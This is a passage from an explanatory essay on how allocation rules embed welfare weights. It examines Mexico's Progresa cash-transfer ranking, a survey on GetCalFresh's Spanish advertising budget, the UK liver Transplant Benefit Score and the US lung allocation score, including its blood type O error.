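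The trial followed people for less than three years after a single large grant and included only people poor enough to have a thatched roof. The pattern might differ for small monthly payments, which people are more likely to spend on food than to invest. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and was on its board when the 2022 version appeared.

### Working backwards from Mexico's ranking

A government's choice of whom to pay reveals something about its welfare weights, even if it has never stated them. If a ministry knows that household B would gain 1.6 times as much as household A and still pays A, its weight on A must be at least 1.6 times its weight on B. One choice gives only that lower limit, but a ranking of thousands of households contains enough comparisons to estimate the weights. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates them for Progresa, the Mexican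 programme that became a model for cash transfers in many other countries.

Progresa began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos (about $20) a month, on condition that they went to regular medical check-ups or sent their children to school. Nearly all met the conditions. The programme ranked households in poor villages by a score based on factors such as income, housing, occupation and whether the family spoke an indigenous language. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages about two years before it reached another 186, so researchers could measure the effects of the payments.

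In the model, the value of paying household i is

wᵢ × (a + b₁g₁ᵢ + b₂g₂ᵢ + b₃g₃ᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the household's welfare weight. The three g terms are the household's predicted changes in consumption, children's sick days and missed school days, and each b is the value placed on the corresponding change. The number a is the value of paying a household regardless of those three outcomes.

Björkegren and colleagues first used the trial to predict the changes for each household. They then searched for the weights that made the programme's real ranking of 7,767 households most likely, allowing for some random error. Each household had at least one child aged five or under and another aged six to 16.

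A household can rank high because it gains a lot or because the programme favours it, and the method has to separate the two. The researchers assumed that some traits, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men over 54, affect a household's gains but not its welfare weight. Two households that differ only in these traits then have the same weight, so any difference in their rank must come from their gains or from error. If officials cared about one of these traits for its own sake, the estimates would be wrong.

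The table shows how each trait multiplies a household's priority or weight. The second column describes the ranking before any allowance for gains. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, who chose between imaginary households.

| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | × 1.83 | × 0.84 | × 1.06 | × 1.07 |
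| Twice the income | × 0.85 | × 0.88 | × 0.95 | × 0.95 |
| One more member | × 1.12 | × 1.11 | × 1.09 | × 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | × 0.82 | × 0.85 | × 0.99 | × 1.04 |
| Head finished middle school | × 0.37 | × 0.48 | × 0.66 | × 0.94 |

The most surprising result is for indigenous households, which ranked much higher than others but gained so much more from the money that a planner with no preference for them would have ranked them higher still. The weight of 0.84 is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of percentages, or used only the eligibility list, the estimated weight rose above 1, though it stayed below what the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger gains explain most of these households' priority, but not that Progresa disfavoured them.

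Income also has a larger effect than its weight alone implies. A weight that falls by 12 per cent when income doubles corresponds to an r of only about 0.19. But the model measures gains in consumption as percentages, and a given number of pesos is a larger percentage of a poor family's consumption. With both effects included, the preference for the poor in the consumption part of the objective is closer to an r of 1.2.

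The government changed the score in 2003 to give more priority to older and smaller households. The new score implied a smaller extra weight for poor families and a slightly larger one for indigenous families. These changes brought it closer to the residents' answers on most traits.

### What Progresa valued for families

Progresa's documents list children's health and education among its aims, but in the model these account for less than 1 per cent of the value implied by the 1999 ranking. About 45 per cent comes from higher consumption and 55 per cent from paying the family at all. The share for health and education is so small partly because the programme hardly changed the number of missed school days. On average, it raised consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child.

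The other reason is that parents decide how to spend the money, so each b measures how much more the programme values an outcome than the parents do. A low figure for schooling may mean only that officials and parents agreed about its importance. The high figure for consumption means that the ranking favoured families who would spend the money over those who would save it, by more than the families' own choices would justify. Economists call this paternalism. Residents in the 2023 survey broadly supported it, and put more weight on children's health than the 1999 ranking did.

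The researchers then calculated who would have been paid under other preferences, keeping the number of recipients the same. Caring only about school attendance would have prioritised richer and smaller families and cut missed school days by about 14 per cent compared with the real ranking. Caring only about health would have cut sick days by 7 per cent, and caring only about consumption would have raised it by less than 2 per cent. A ranking based on the residents' answers would have done slightly better than the real one on all three measures. So the weights greatly affected who got paid but had a fairly small effect on average results.

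### When a choice is a mistake

The method assumes that the ranking reflects what officials wanted. Suppose a ministry pays A because it wrongly believes B would gain only 0.4. The ministry may care about both households equally, but the method would imply that it counts A at least 1.6 times as much as B. This is a serious problem in Mexico because the officials who designed the score could not have known the estimated gains. Those estimates come from a survey in November 1999, more than a year after the programme began paying families.

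It is also doubtful that anyone chose these welfare weights. To build the score, statisticians classified households as poor or not by their income per person, then looked for the combination of traits that best reproduced that classification. Indigenous families probably ranked high because being indigenous helped to predict poverty. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as the values consistent with the policy, which may differ from the values of the people who made it.

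Some kinds of need are also missing from the data. If officials favoured families in distress, and those families also spent more of the money on food, the method could record the officials' concern about distress as a preference for consumption. Recipients in Progresa villages also shared money with their neighbours. If some kinds of family shared more than others, the estimates would leave out part of the benefit of paying those families.

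The method is more useful for checking a rule before a government adopts it, since officials can then compare the implied weights with what they intended. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same researchers, calls this a value audit and suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and present the results at a public hearing. The charity would need good estimates of who benefits, which usually come from a trial.

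### Asking people about food-benefit advertising

An agency can also ask the public directly what it prefers, but the answers depend on the question. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied a choice facing GetCalFresh, a website that the charity Code for America runs to help Californians apply for food benefits. GetCalFresh spent about $400 a day on Google advertising in San Diego County. About 23 per cent of adults below the poverty line there mainly speak Spanish, but under Google's default settings only about 7 per cent of the resulting applications came from Spanish speakers, because reaching them cost more.

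The researchers estimated that GetCalFresh would get 36 applications a day from English speakers and three from Spanish speakers if it spent its whole budget on English advertisements. It would get seven from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers if it spent the whole budget on Spanish advertisements. It would have to spend about two-fifths of the budget on Spanish advertisements to raise Spanish speakers' share of applications to 23 per cent. It would then get about 24 applications a day from English speakers and seven from Spanish speakers, a total of 31 instead of 39.

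The researchers surveyed American Democrats and Republicans, 1,532 of whom passed checks for attention and understanding of the choice. Each person saw one of five versions of the costs, two based on the real advertising and three invented. Respondents compared six ways of spending the budget, two at a time, and chose the better of each pair. In the two realistic versions, 26 to 27 per cent of Democrats and 46 to 48 per cent of Republicans most preferred the budget that produced the most applications. Most respondents in both parties would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers.

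Support for the largest total of applications was higher when the only alternative was the budget that matched the 23 per cent share. In that case, 31 to 37 per cent of Democrats and 49 to 58 per cent of Republicans chose the largest total. Results were much the same when a similar question described two men with opposing views of fairness and asked respondents whose opinion was closer to their own.

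The majority reversed on a third question, in which people chose between recruiting one Spanish speaker and recruiting several English speakers (three in one version and six in the other). Most members of both parties chose the English speakers. The version with six exaggerated how many English speakers would be lost for each Spanish speaker gained. According to the researchers' own figures for that version, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements would lose 29 English speakers and gain ten Spanish speakers, or about three for one.

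These answers can be consistent only if respondents do not give each applicant a fixed welfare weight. Someone who values one Spanish speaker as much as two English speakers should spend the whole budget on English advertisements, and someone who values one as much as four should spend it all on Spanish ones. Many respondents preferred to split the budget. They seem to have cared about the balance between the groups, so that the first few Spanish speakers mattered more to them than later ones. Asking about a single Spanish speaker would not reveal this preference, and no formula that multiplies fixed weights by gains can represent it.

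The comparison of budgets is the better guide because it is closer to GetCalFresh's real decision, but it probably pushed people towards balance. The researchers told respondents that 23 per cent of poor residents spoke Spanish, which gave them an obvious target, and some may have picked the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also lacked the money to run the survey in Spanish or to recruit people who receive food benefits, so the results mostly show what other Americans think is fair to those groups.

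GetCalFresh has since changed its advertising budget so that Spanish speakers' share of applications roughly matches their share of the poor. Whether this leaves less need unmet depends on how many of the English speakers who no longer see an advertisement find another way to apply. If most do, the change does little harm, but the study counted only applications made through the website, so applications made in other ways would not appear in its data.

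## Donated livers and lungs: setting weights on competing aims

Researchers had to infer the welfare weights behind Mexico's cash transfers from its ranking of households. Organ allocation is more open, because British and American transplant bodies publish the formulas that rank patients for a dead donor's liver or lungs. The stated need is a transplant before the patient dies or becomes too ill for surgery. Two aims follow from this need, and they can conflict. One is to help the patient who will die soonest without the organ, and the other is to help the patient who will live longest with it. The UK liver formula subtracts a patient's expected survival without a transplant from their expected survival with one. The American lung score adds points for each aim to points for seven other considerations. The officials who designed it first asked patients, clinicians and the public how much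 each should count.

No allocation formula can meet the need for organs, because too few are donated. On 1 April 2023, 815 people in the UK were waiting for a liver, and another 1,148 joined the list over the next twelve months. In that time, 1,510 people in the UK donated an organ of any kind after death. Even if each had supplied a usable liver, about 450 patients would have gone without, unless surgeons had split some livers between two people.

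### The five-year window for livers

Before 2018 the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared this system with national ranking by need, by survival after a transplant, and by benefit, the difference a transplant makes. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. Since March 2018 a national scheme has used this ranking to offer livers from brain-dead donors.

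NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

TBS = M2 − M1.

M2 is the patient's predicted survival over the five years after a transplant with a particular donor's liver, and M1 is their predicted survival over the same five years if they stay on the waiting list. Both are measured in days, so neither can exceed 1,826. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, so the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

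Suppose two patients compete for a liver, and doctors somehow know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2 | 0.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 10 |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 28 | 9.5 |
| Years gained within the five-year window | 3 | 4.5 |

B gets the liver, although A would gain almost three times as many years. The score counts A's survival with a transplant as five years however long she would live, so it can rise only if her expected survival without one falls. With a ten-year window, B would still come first, by 9.5 years to 8. A would come first only if the window were longer than 11.5 years.

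The window is easier to defend if another liver will become available. Without a transplant, B will be dead in six months, while A can wait, and in a year and a half she will also score 4.5. Helping B first could therefore save both, although A would be seriously ill while she waited and might deteriorate faster than the model predicts. The window also avoids relying on predictions over 20 or 30 years, which would be far less reliable than predictions over five.

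### Equally ill patients of different ages

Researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. They used representative synthetic data for the donor details and other missing facts. The table gives the median for each age group. UKELD is a British measure of how severe a patient's liver disease is, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the list.

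| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant (days) | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, up to five years (days) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score (days) | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high as younger ones, almost entirely because of differences in predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by less than a month. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach that score. The American formula and the one used by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, did not favour older patients in this way.

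If older people with the same test results really die three times as fast, a score that aims to prevent deaths should take that into account. The researchers doubted the predictions, though, because follow-up was short and the waiting-list data had biases. Such data cannot show how soon a very ill young patient who got a transplant quickly would have died without one.

After the scheme began, livers went to older patients instead of younger ones, death rates became about equal across the age range, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, and that NHS Blood and Transplant defends the system as a hard choice meant to save as many lives as possible. Any ranking by urgency makes less urgent patients wait longer, so a longer wait alone is not evidence of unmet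 need. Equal death rates are a good defence if need means avoiding death on the waiting list, but a weaker one if it includes the years a person stands to lose, because a death at 30 then counts for more than a death at 64.

The scheme's designers tested it in Allen, Taylor and colleagues' *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built the two survival models from national records, then simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. This guards against models that fit only the data they were built on. It gives less protection against a bias that runs through all the records, such as the one just described. The designers also have a sound reason to include the wait, because British policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the day a patient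 joins the list, so a death on the list counts against the scheme.

Patients with liver cancer are harder to place in the same ranking because their livers may work fairly well while a tumour grows. Blood tests that reveal danger in other patients can therefore make them look safe. Bilirubin, for example, builds up in the blood when the liver fails, but the original model's reference patient with cancer had a level of 22, compared with 62 for the reference patient without cancer. The model has to estimate the danger from cancer largely from the size and number of tumours and a blood marker, and an error in that estimate would misplace the whole group.

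NHS Blood and Transplant has since re-estimated the models and examined how a different reference year would change the scores of people on the list. The original reference patients without cancer had registered in 2006, and those with cancer in 2009. The trends were inconsistent within and between the two groups. If survival has improved more in one group than in the other, a new reference year can move livers between them.

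### How the lung score adds up

Until 2023 the United States sorted lung patients into 36 classes by such things as age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each class. A patient 251 nautical miles away could miss out to a much less urgent one 249 miles away. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, replaced the classes with the Composite Allocation Score on 9 March 2023. In their briefing for its board, Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the formula:

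score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉.

Each r is a patient's rating from 0 to 1 on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The original weights add up to 100. The table also gives the weights in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2026.

| Attribute | What earns points | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
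| Post-transplant survival | Many expected days of life in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Compatibility with few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Compatibility with few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Compatibility with few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past donation | Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
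| Travel and proximity (two attributes until 2026) | A hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

A weight shows only the most points an attribute can give. The rating scale decides how many a patient gets. For someone expected to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the original urgency points are

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24.

This curve is steep for patients near death. A patient expected to live 10 days gets two points more than one expected to live 20, but the difference between 340 and 350 days is worth about a tenth of a point. Points for expected survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, as 25 × s/1,826, where s is the expected number of days.

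Urgency and survival after transplant have equal weights, but urgency can change a patient's score more. In the score's first months of use, the median adult on the list could expect 329 days of life in the next year without a transplant and 1,430 days in the five years after one. That patient would receive 0.4 points for urgency and 19.6 for survival afterwards. Most patients have similar prospects after surgery (a standard deviation of 99 days, or about 1.4 points), so their survival points differ little, whereas a patient close to death gains more than 20 points on everyone else for urgency.

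The points also imply how much of one aim offsets another. A candidate gets 20 points for being a child, so an adult would need to have only about 24 days to live to tie with an otherwise identical teenager who was certain to survive the year.

### From pairwise comparisons to weights

To choose the weights, OPTN began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns people's judgments about the aims into numbers. Participants compare two aims at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

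Suppose a participant compares the importance of three aims. She rates urgency at 2 relative to survival after the transplant and at 6 relative to a short distance, and she rates survival at 4 relative to a short distance. The ratings go into a grid, with the reverse comparisons entered as reciprocals. The geometric mean of each row (the cube root of the product of its three entries) measures that aim's importance, and dividing it by the sum of the three means gives the aim's weight.

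| | Urgency | Survival | Short distance | Geometric mean | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32 |
| Short distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9 |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival four times as much as distance, urgency should matter eight times as much as distance, but she said six. The method gives a ratio of 6.6.

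In the real exercise, 196 people compared six aims in 15 pairs and answered one more question about the two kinds of distance. They took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute for each comparison. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 44 per cent of them worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients or their relatives. Most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives. People still waiting were therefore a small minority, and anyone whose doctor had never referred them for a transplant was unlikely to hear of the exercise. Alcorn warned the lung committee, the specialists who advise the board, not to treat the exercise as a survey of public opinion.

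The groups disagreed about the central conflict, between urgency and survival in the first year after a transplant. When they weighed only these two aims, members of the general public put 64 per cent of the weight on survival, while staff of transplant hospitals put 56 per cent on urgency. Only staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked past living donors first.

The participants' figures in the next table count each group equally. The first column gives researchers' estimate of the weights implied by past rankings under the old rules.

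| Aim | Old rules (%) | Participants (%) | Adopted for 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after the transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 |
| Access for children | 4 | 22 | 20 |
| Access for patients who are hard to match | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Priority for past living donors | – | 11 | 5 |
| Short distance | 81 | 10 | 10 |

The 81 per cent figure is misleading because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that it would be far lower over realistic distances. The whole exercise has the same problem, because people cannot sensibly say how much distance matters compared with urgency unless they know whether the choice is between 50 miles and 100 or between 50 and 4,000.

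### What the simulations and the committee changed

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, simulated ten sets of weights. The table shows some results from its second round.

| Weights on urgency, survival and distance | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of a transplant (%) | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
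| Old rules | 435 | 23.4 | 195 |
| 25, 25 and 10 (adopted) | 260 | 23.4 | 353 |
| 22.5, 22.5 and 15 | 269 | 23.6 | 283 |
| 20, 20 and 20 | 280 | 24.1 | 236 |
| 33.3, 16.7 and 10 | 231 | 23.7 | 345 |

Every new set of weights cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival prevented the most deaths on the list, but the committee preferred equal weights, partly because most participants had favoured them. Miller and Alcorn add that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after the transplant, though this is hard to see from the averages in the table. Compared with doubling the weight on urgency, equal weights led to 29 more deaths on the list and lowered the death rate after surgery by 0.27 percentage points. That lower rate would make up for the 29 deaths only if the simulation covered more than 10,000 transplants.

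Miller and Alcorn also say that participants wanted urgency and survival to make up about a quarter of the score each, more than the 18 and 19 per cent found when every group counted equally. A separate analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that raising the weight for children above 20 per cent did little to improve their access. Participants had asked for a weight close to 20 per cent.

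The committee's own judgment mattered most for past living donors, whose weight it set at less than half of what participants wanted. It argued that such donors very rarely need lungs and that a larger weight would take points from something else. Neither reason is strong, because giving priority to a few patients has little effect on others, and shrinking all the other weights in proportion would not change the order of everyone else.

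Committee members also did the pairwise exercise. OPTN (2020) records that they reviewed the community's ranking before a meeting, to prepare for retaking the exercise. This is a reasonable way to deliberate, but it means their second set of answers was not independent of the community's.

### The error that cost patients with blood type O

People with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every blood type. The old classes protected type O patients by putting patients with the donor's blood type ahead of those with a different but compatible type. The new score used points instead.

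It gave them very few. The three attributes for patients who are hard to match shared a steep curve,

5 × (100^x − 1)/99,

where x is the share of donors a patient cannot accept. About half of donors are unsuitable for a type O patient, so x is 0.5 and the patient gets 5 × 9/99, or 0.455 points. The nominal weight of 5 per cent was therefore less than half of 1 per cent in practice for the blood type with the greatest difficulty.

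The simulation should have revealed the problem, but it let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type and predicted that they would get transplants faster. In the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. OPTN discovered the error in the simulation in July 2023. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that over six months, type O transplants fell from 646 to 601 while all lung transplants rose by 11.2 per cent.

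On 27 September 2023 the network raised the points for type O to 5, type B to 2.24 and type A to 0.30. Type AB, which can accept any donor, stayed at zero. Under the first version of the score, a type O patient expected to live 300 days of the next year without a transplant would tie with an otherwise identical type A patient expected to live 277 days. After the correction, she would tie with a type A patient expected to live 157 days.

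Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adult patients in the 201 days before the correction with those in the 201 days after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the correction, type O patients got transplants at 40 per cent of the rate of similar type A patients. Afterwards their rate rose by 29 per cent, to 52 per cent of that benchmark, but was still the lowest of any blood type.

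Type O patients were systematically under-served. Doctors had measured patients' condition separately from their blood type, the lungs came from the same supply, the group was identifiable in advance, and the fall appeared in both monitoring reports. Some disadvantage is unavoidable, since type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors. But they made up 49 per cent of adults on the list and could accept lungs from about half of all donors, so biology alone does not explain a rate as low as 40 per cent.

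Lyden and colleagues estimated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, with the same number of transplants, type O patients would have received about 58 more and type A patients about 48 fewer. Total deaths on the list would have stayed at about 105, with four or five fewer among type O patients and about four more among type A, so the total alone would not have revealed a problem with the score.

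### Results since 2023

The score as a whole seems to have helped the most urgent patients. A study reported in RT Magazine found that the most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die on the waiting list than under the system before 2017. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early analyses, also found more transplants and fewer deaths among those waiting. These are comparisons over time, so they include the effects of other changes in treatment and donor supply.

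The rise in transplants is weaker evidence for the score, which changes the order of the waiting list but not the number of lungs donated. Hospitals used 17.8 per cent of donors' lungs in the first three months, up from 16.5 per cent, but it is unclear whether the score caused this increase. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles, close to the 353 predicted by the simulation. The simulation was accurate about distance but wrong about blood type, which is a reason to check each prediction separately after a launch.

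### Organs given out of order

A high rank helps a patient only if someone offers them the organ. The organisations that recover organs are supposed to work down the list, and each transplant hospital can decline. Because lungs now travel further, more hospitals appear near the top, and each offer takes time while the organ deteriorates. Staff may then skip ahead to a hospital they expect to accept. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that out-of-order allocation had risen since the lung score began. The rise may also have made it harder to judge the correction for blood type O, because lungs allocated out of order go to patients the formula did not choose.

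The board responded by giving more weight to distance, approving the change by 30 to 2 as an emergency measure on 20 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025). The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that point. Out-of-order allocation was already falling towards its pre-2023 level, and simulations linked any weight on distance above 15 per cent to more deaths on the waiting list. Nine committee members still backed 15 per cent as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained.

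The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against the change, describes this as unanimous opposition. That is a fair account of what the committee wanted, but it omits the fallback that nine members supported.

The board raised the weight from 10 to 15 and also replaced the distance scale, so the effect on distant patients is larger than the new weight alone suggests. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 100 nautical miles from the donor got 1.7 points more than one 1,000 miles away. Under the new one, the gap is 9.5 points. Suppose the nearer patient is expected to live 300 days of the next year without a transplant. A more distant patient who is otherwise the same used to match that patient's score if expected to live 227 days, but now matches it only at 89. The gap between patients at 100 and 400 miles has hardly changed. The new formula therefore mainly disadvantages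 urgent patients whose hospitals are far from most donors.

RT Magazine reported on a study that re-ranked patients under the new rules. It found that 23.9 per cent of patients who had been in the top ten for a set of lungs dropped out of the top ten, and that patients with features that make matching difficult, such as blood type O, lost the most priority. A patient who ranks lower on one list may still get lungs from a closer donor. But the change partly undoes the earlier correction for type O.

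Two directors of a Florida transplant programme raised a different objection in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They argued that points for five-year survival already put older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, and that more weight on distance would make it worse. The British complaint about liver allocation is that a five-year measure favours older patients. The complaints differ because the American formula directly rewards long survival after a transplant, while in the British one older patients gain from the prediction that they will die soon without a liver.

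The emergency rule took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. Its effect will be hard to judge because the practice it was meant to stop had already become less common. In November 2025, board members wondered whether that improvement would last once officials stopped watching so closely. They also discussed resuming the network's paused work on moving kidneys, livers and other organs to the kind of scoring formula it uses for lungs.

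### When distrust reduces the supply

In the simulated aid programme, a household that distrusted the organisation went without help itself, but when someone refuses to donate organs, other people who had no part in the decision go without. A loss of trust can therefore do more harm than a poor set of weights. Lyden and colleagues' model predicted about 1,725 lung transplants in the 201 days before the blood-type correction. The correction would have moved 58 of them to type O patients, whereas a 3.4 per cent fall in usable donations would have prevented 58 altogether.

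Donors and their families need to trust not only the ranking but also that doctors will not treat a patient as a donor too early. HRSA ordered stronger safeguards for donation after circulatory death, in which doctors withdraw life support and recover organs once the heart has stopped. Draft rules the board discussed in November 2025 would require staff to reassess the patient's neurological condition every 12 hours, and again within two hours before withdrawing treatment. If anyone involved disagreed about whether the patient still satisfied the criteria, allocation would have to stop while they met. Staff would need the family's explicit consent before giving any drug for the sake of the donation.

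American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System to Improve Outcomes* describes its work with HRSA to overhaul how the network is run and address "eroding public trust", transparency and safety. HRSA planned to publish a scorecard showing how often each recovery organisation departs from the list.

Such a scorecard could lead to wasted organs. Some staff may skip patients to save an organ that would otherwise spoil, and if publicity makes them follow the list too rigidly, fewer organs may be transplanted. Publishing the reason for each departure from the list, and what happened to the organ, would help people tell whether staff were saving an organ or favouring a patient. The rate of departures does not measure trust. To measure that, officials would have to track how many people leave donor registers and how many families refuse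 donation, and check whether either number changes after news of an investigation or a new rule.

The points for past living donors are another way to protect the supply. Several transplant professionals told OPTN that this priority matters when they talk to potential donors. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the priority has little effect on other patients because so few past donors need lungs. That is also a reason to take seriously the larger weight that participants in the pairwise exercise wanted.
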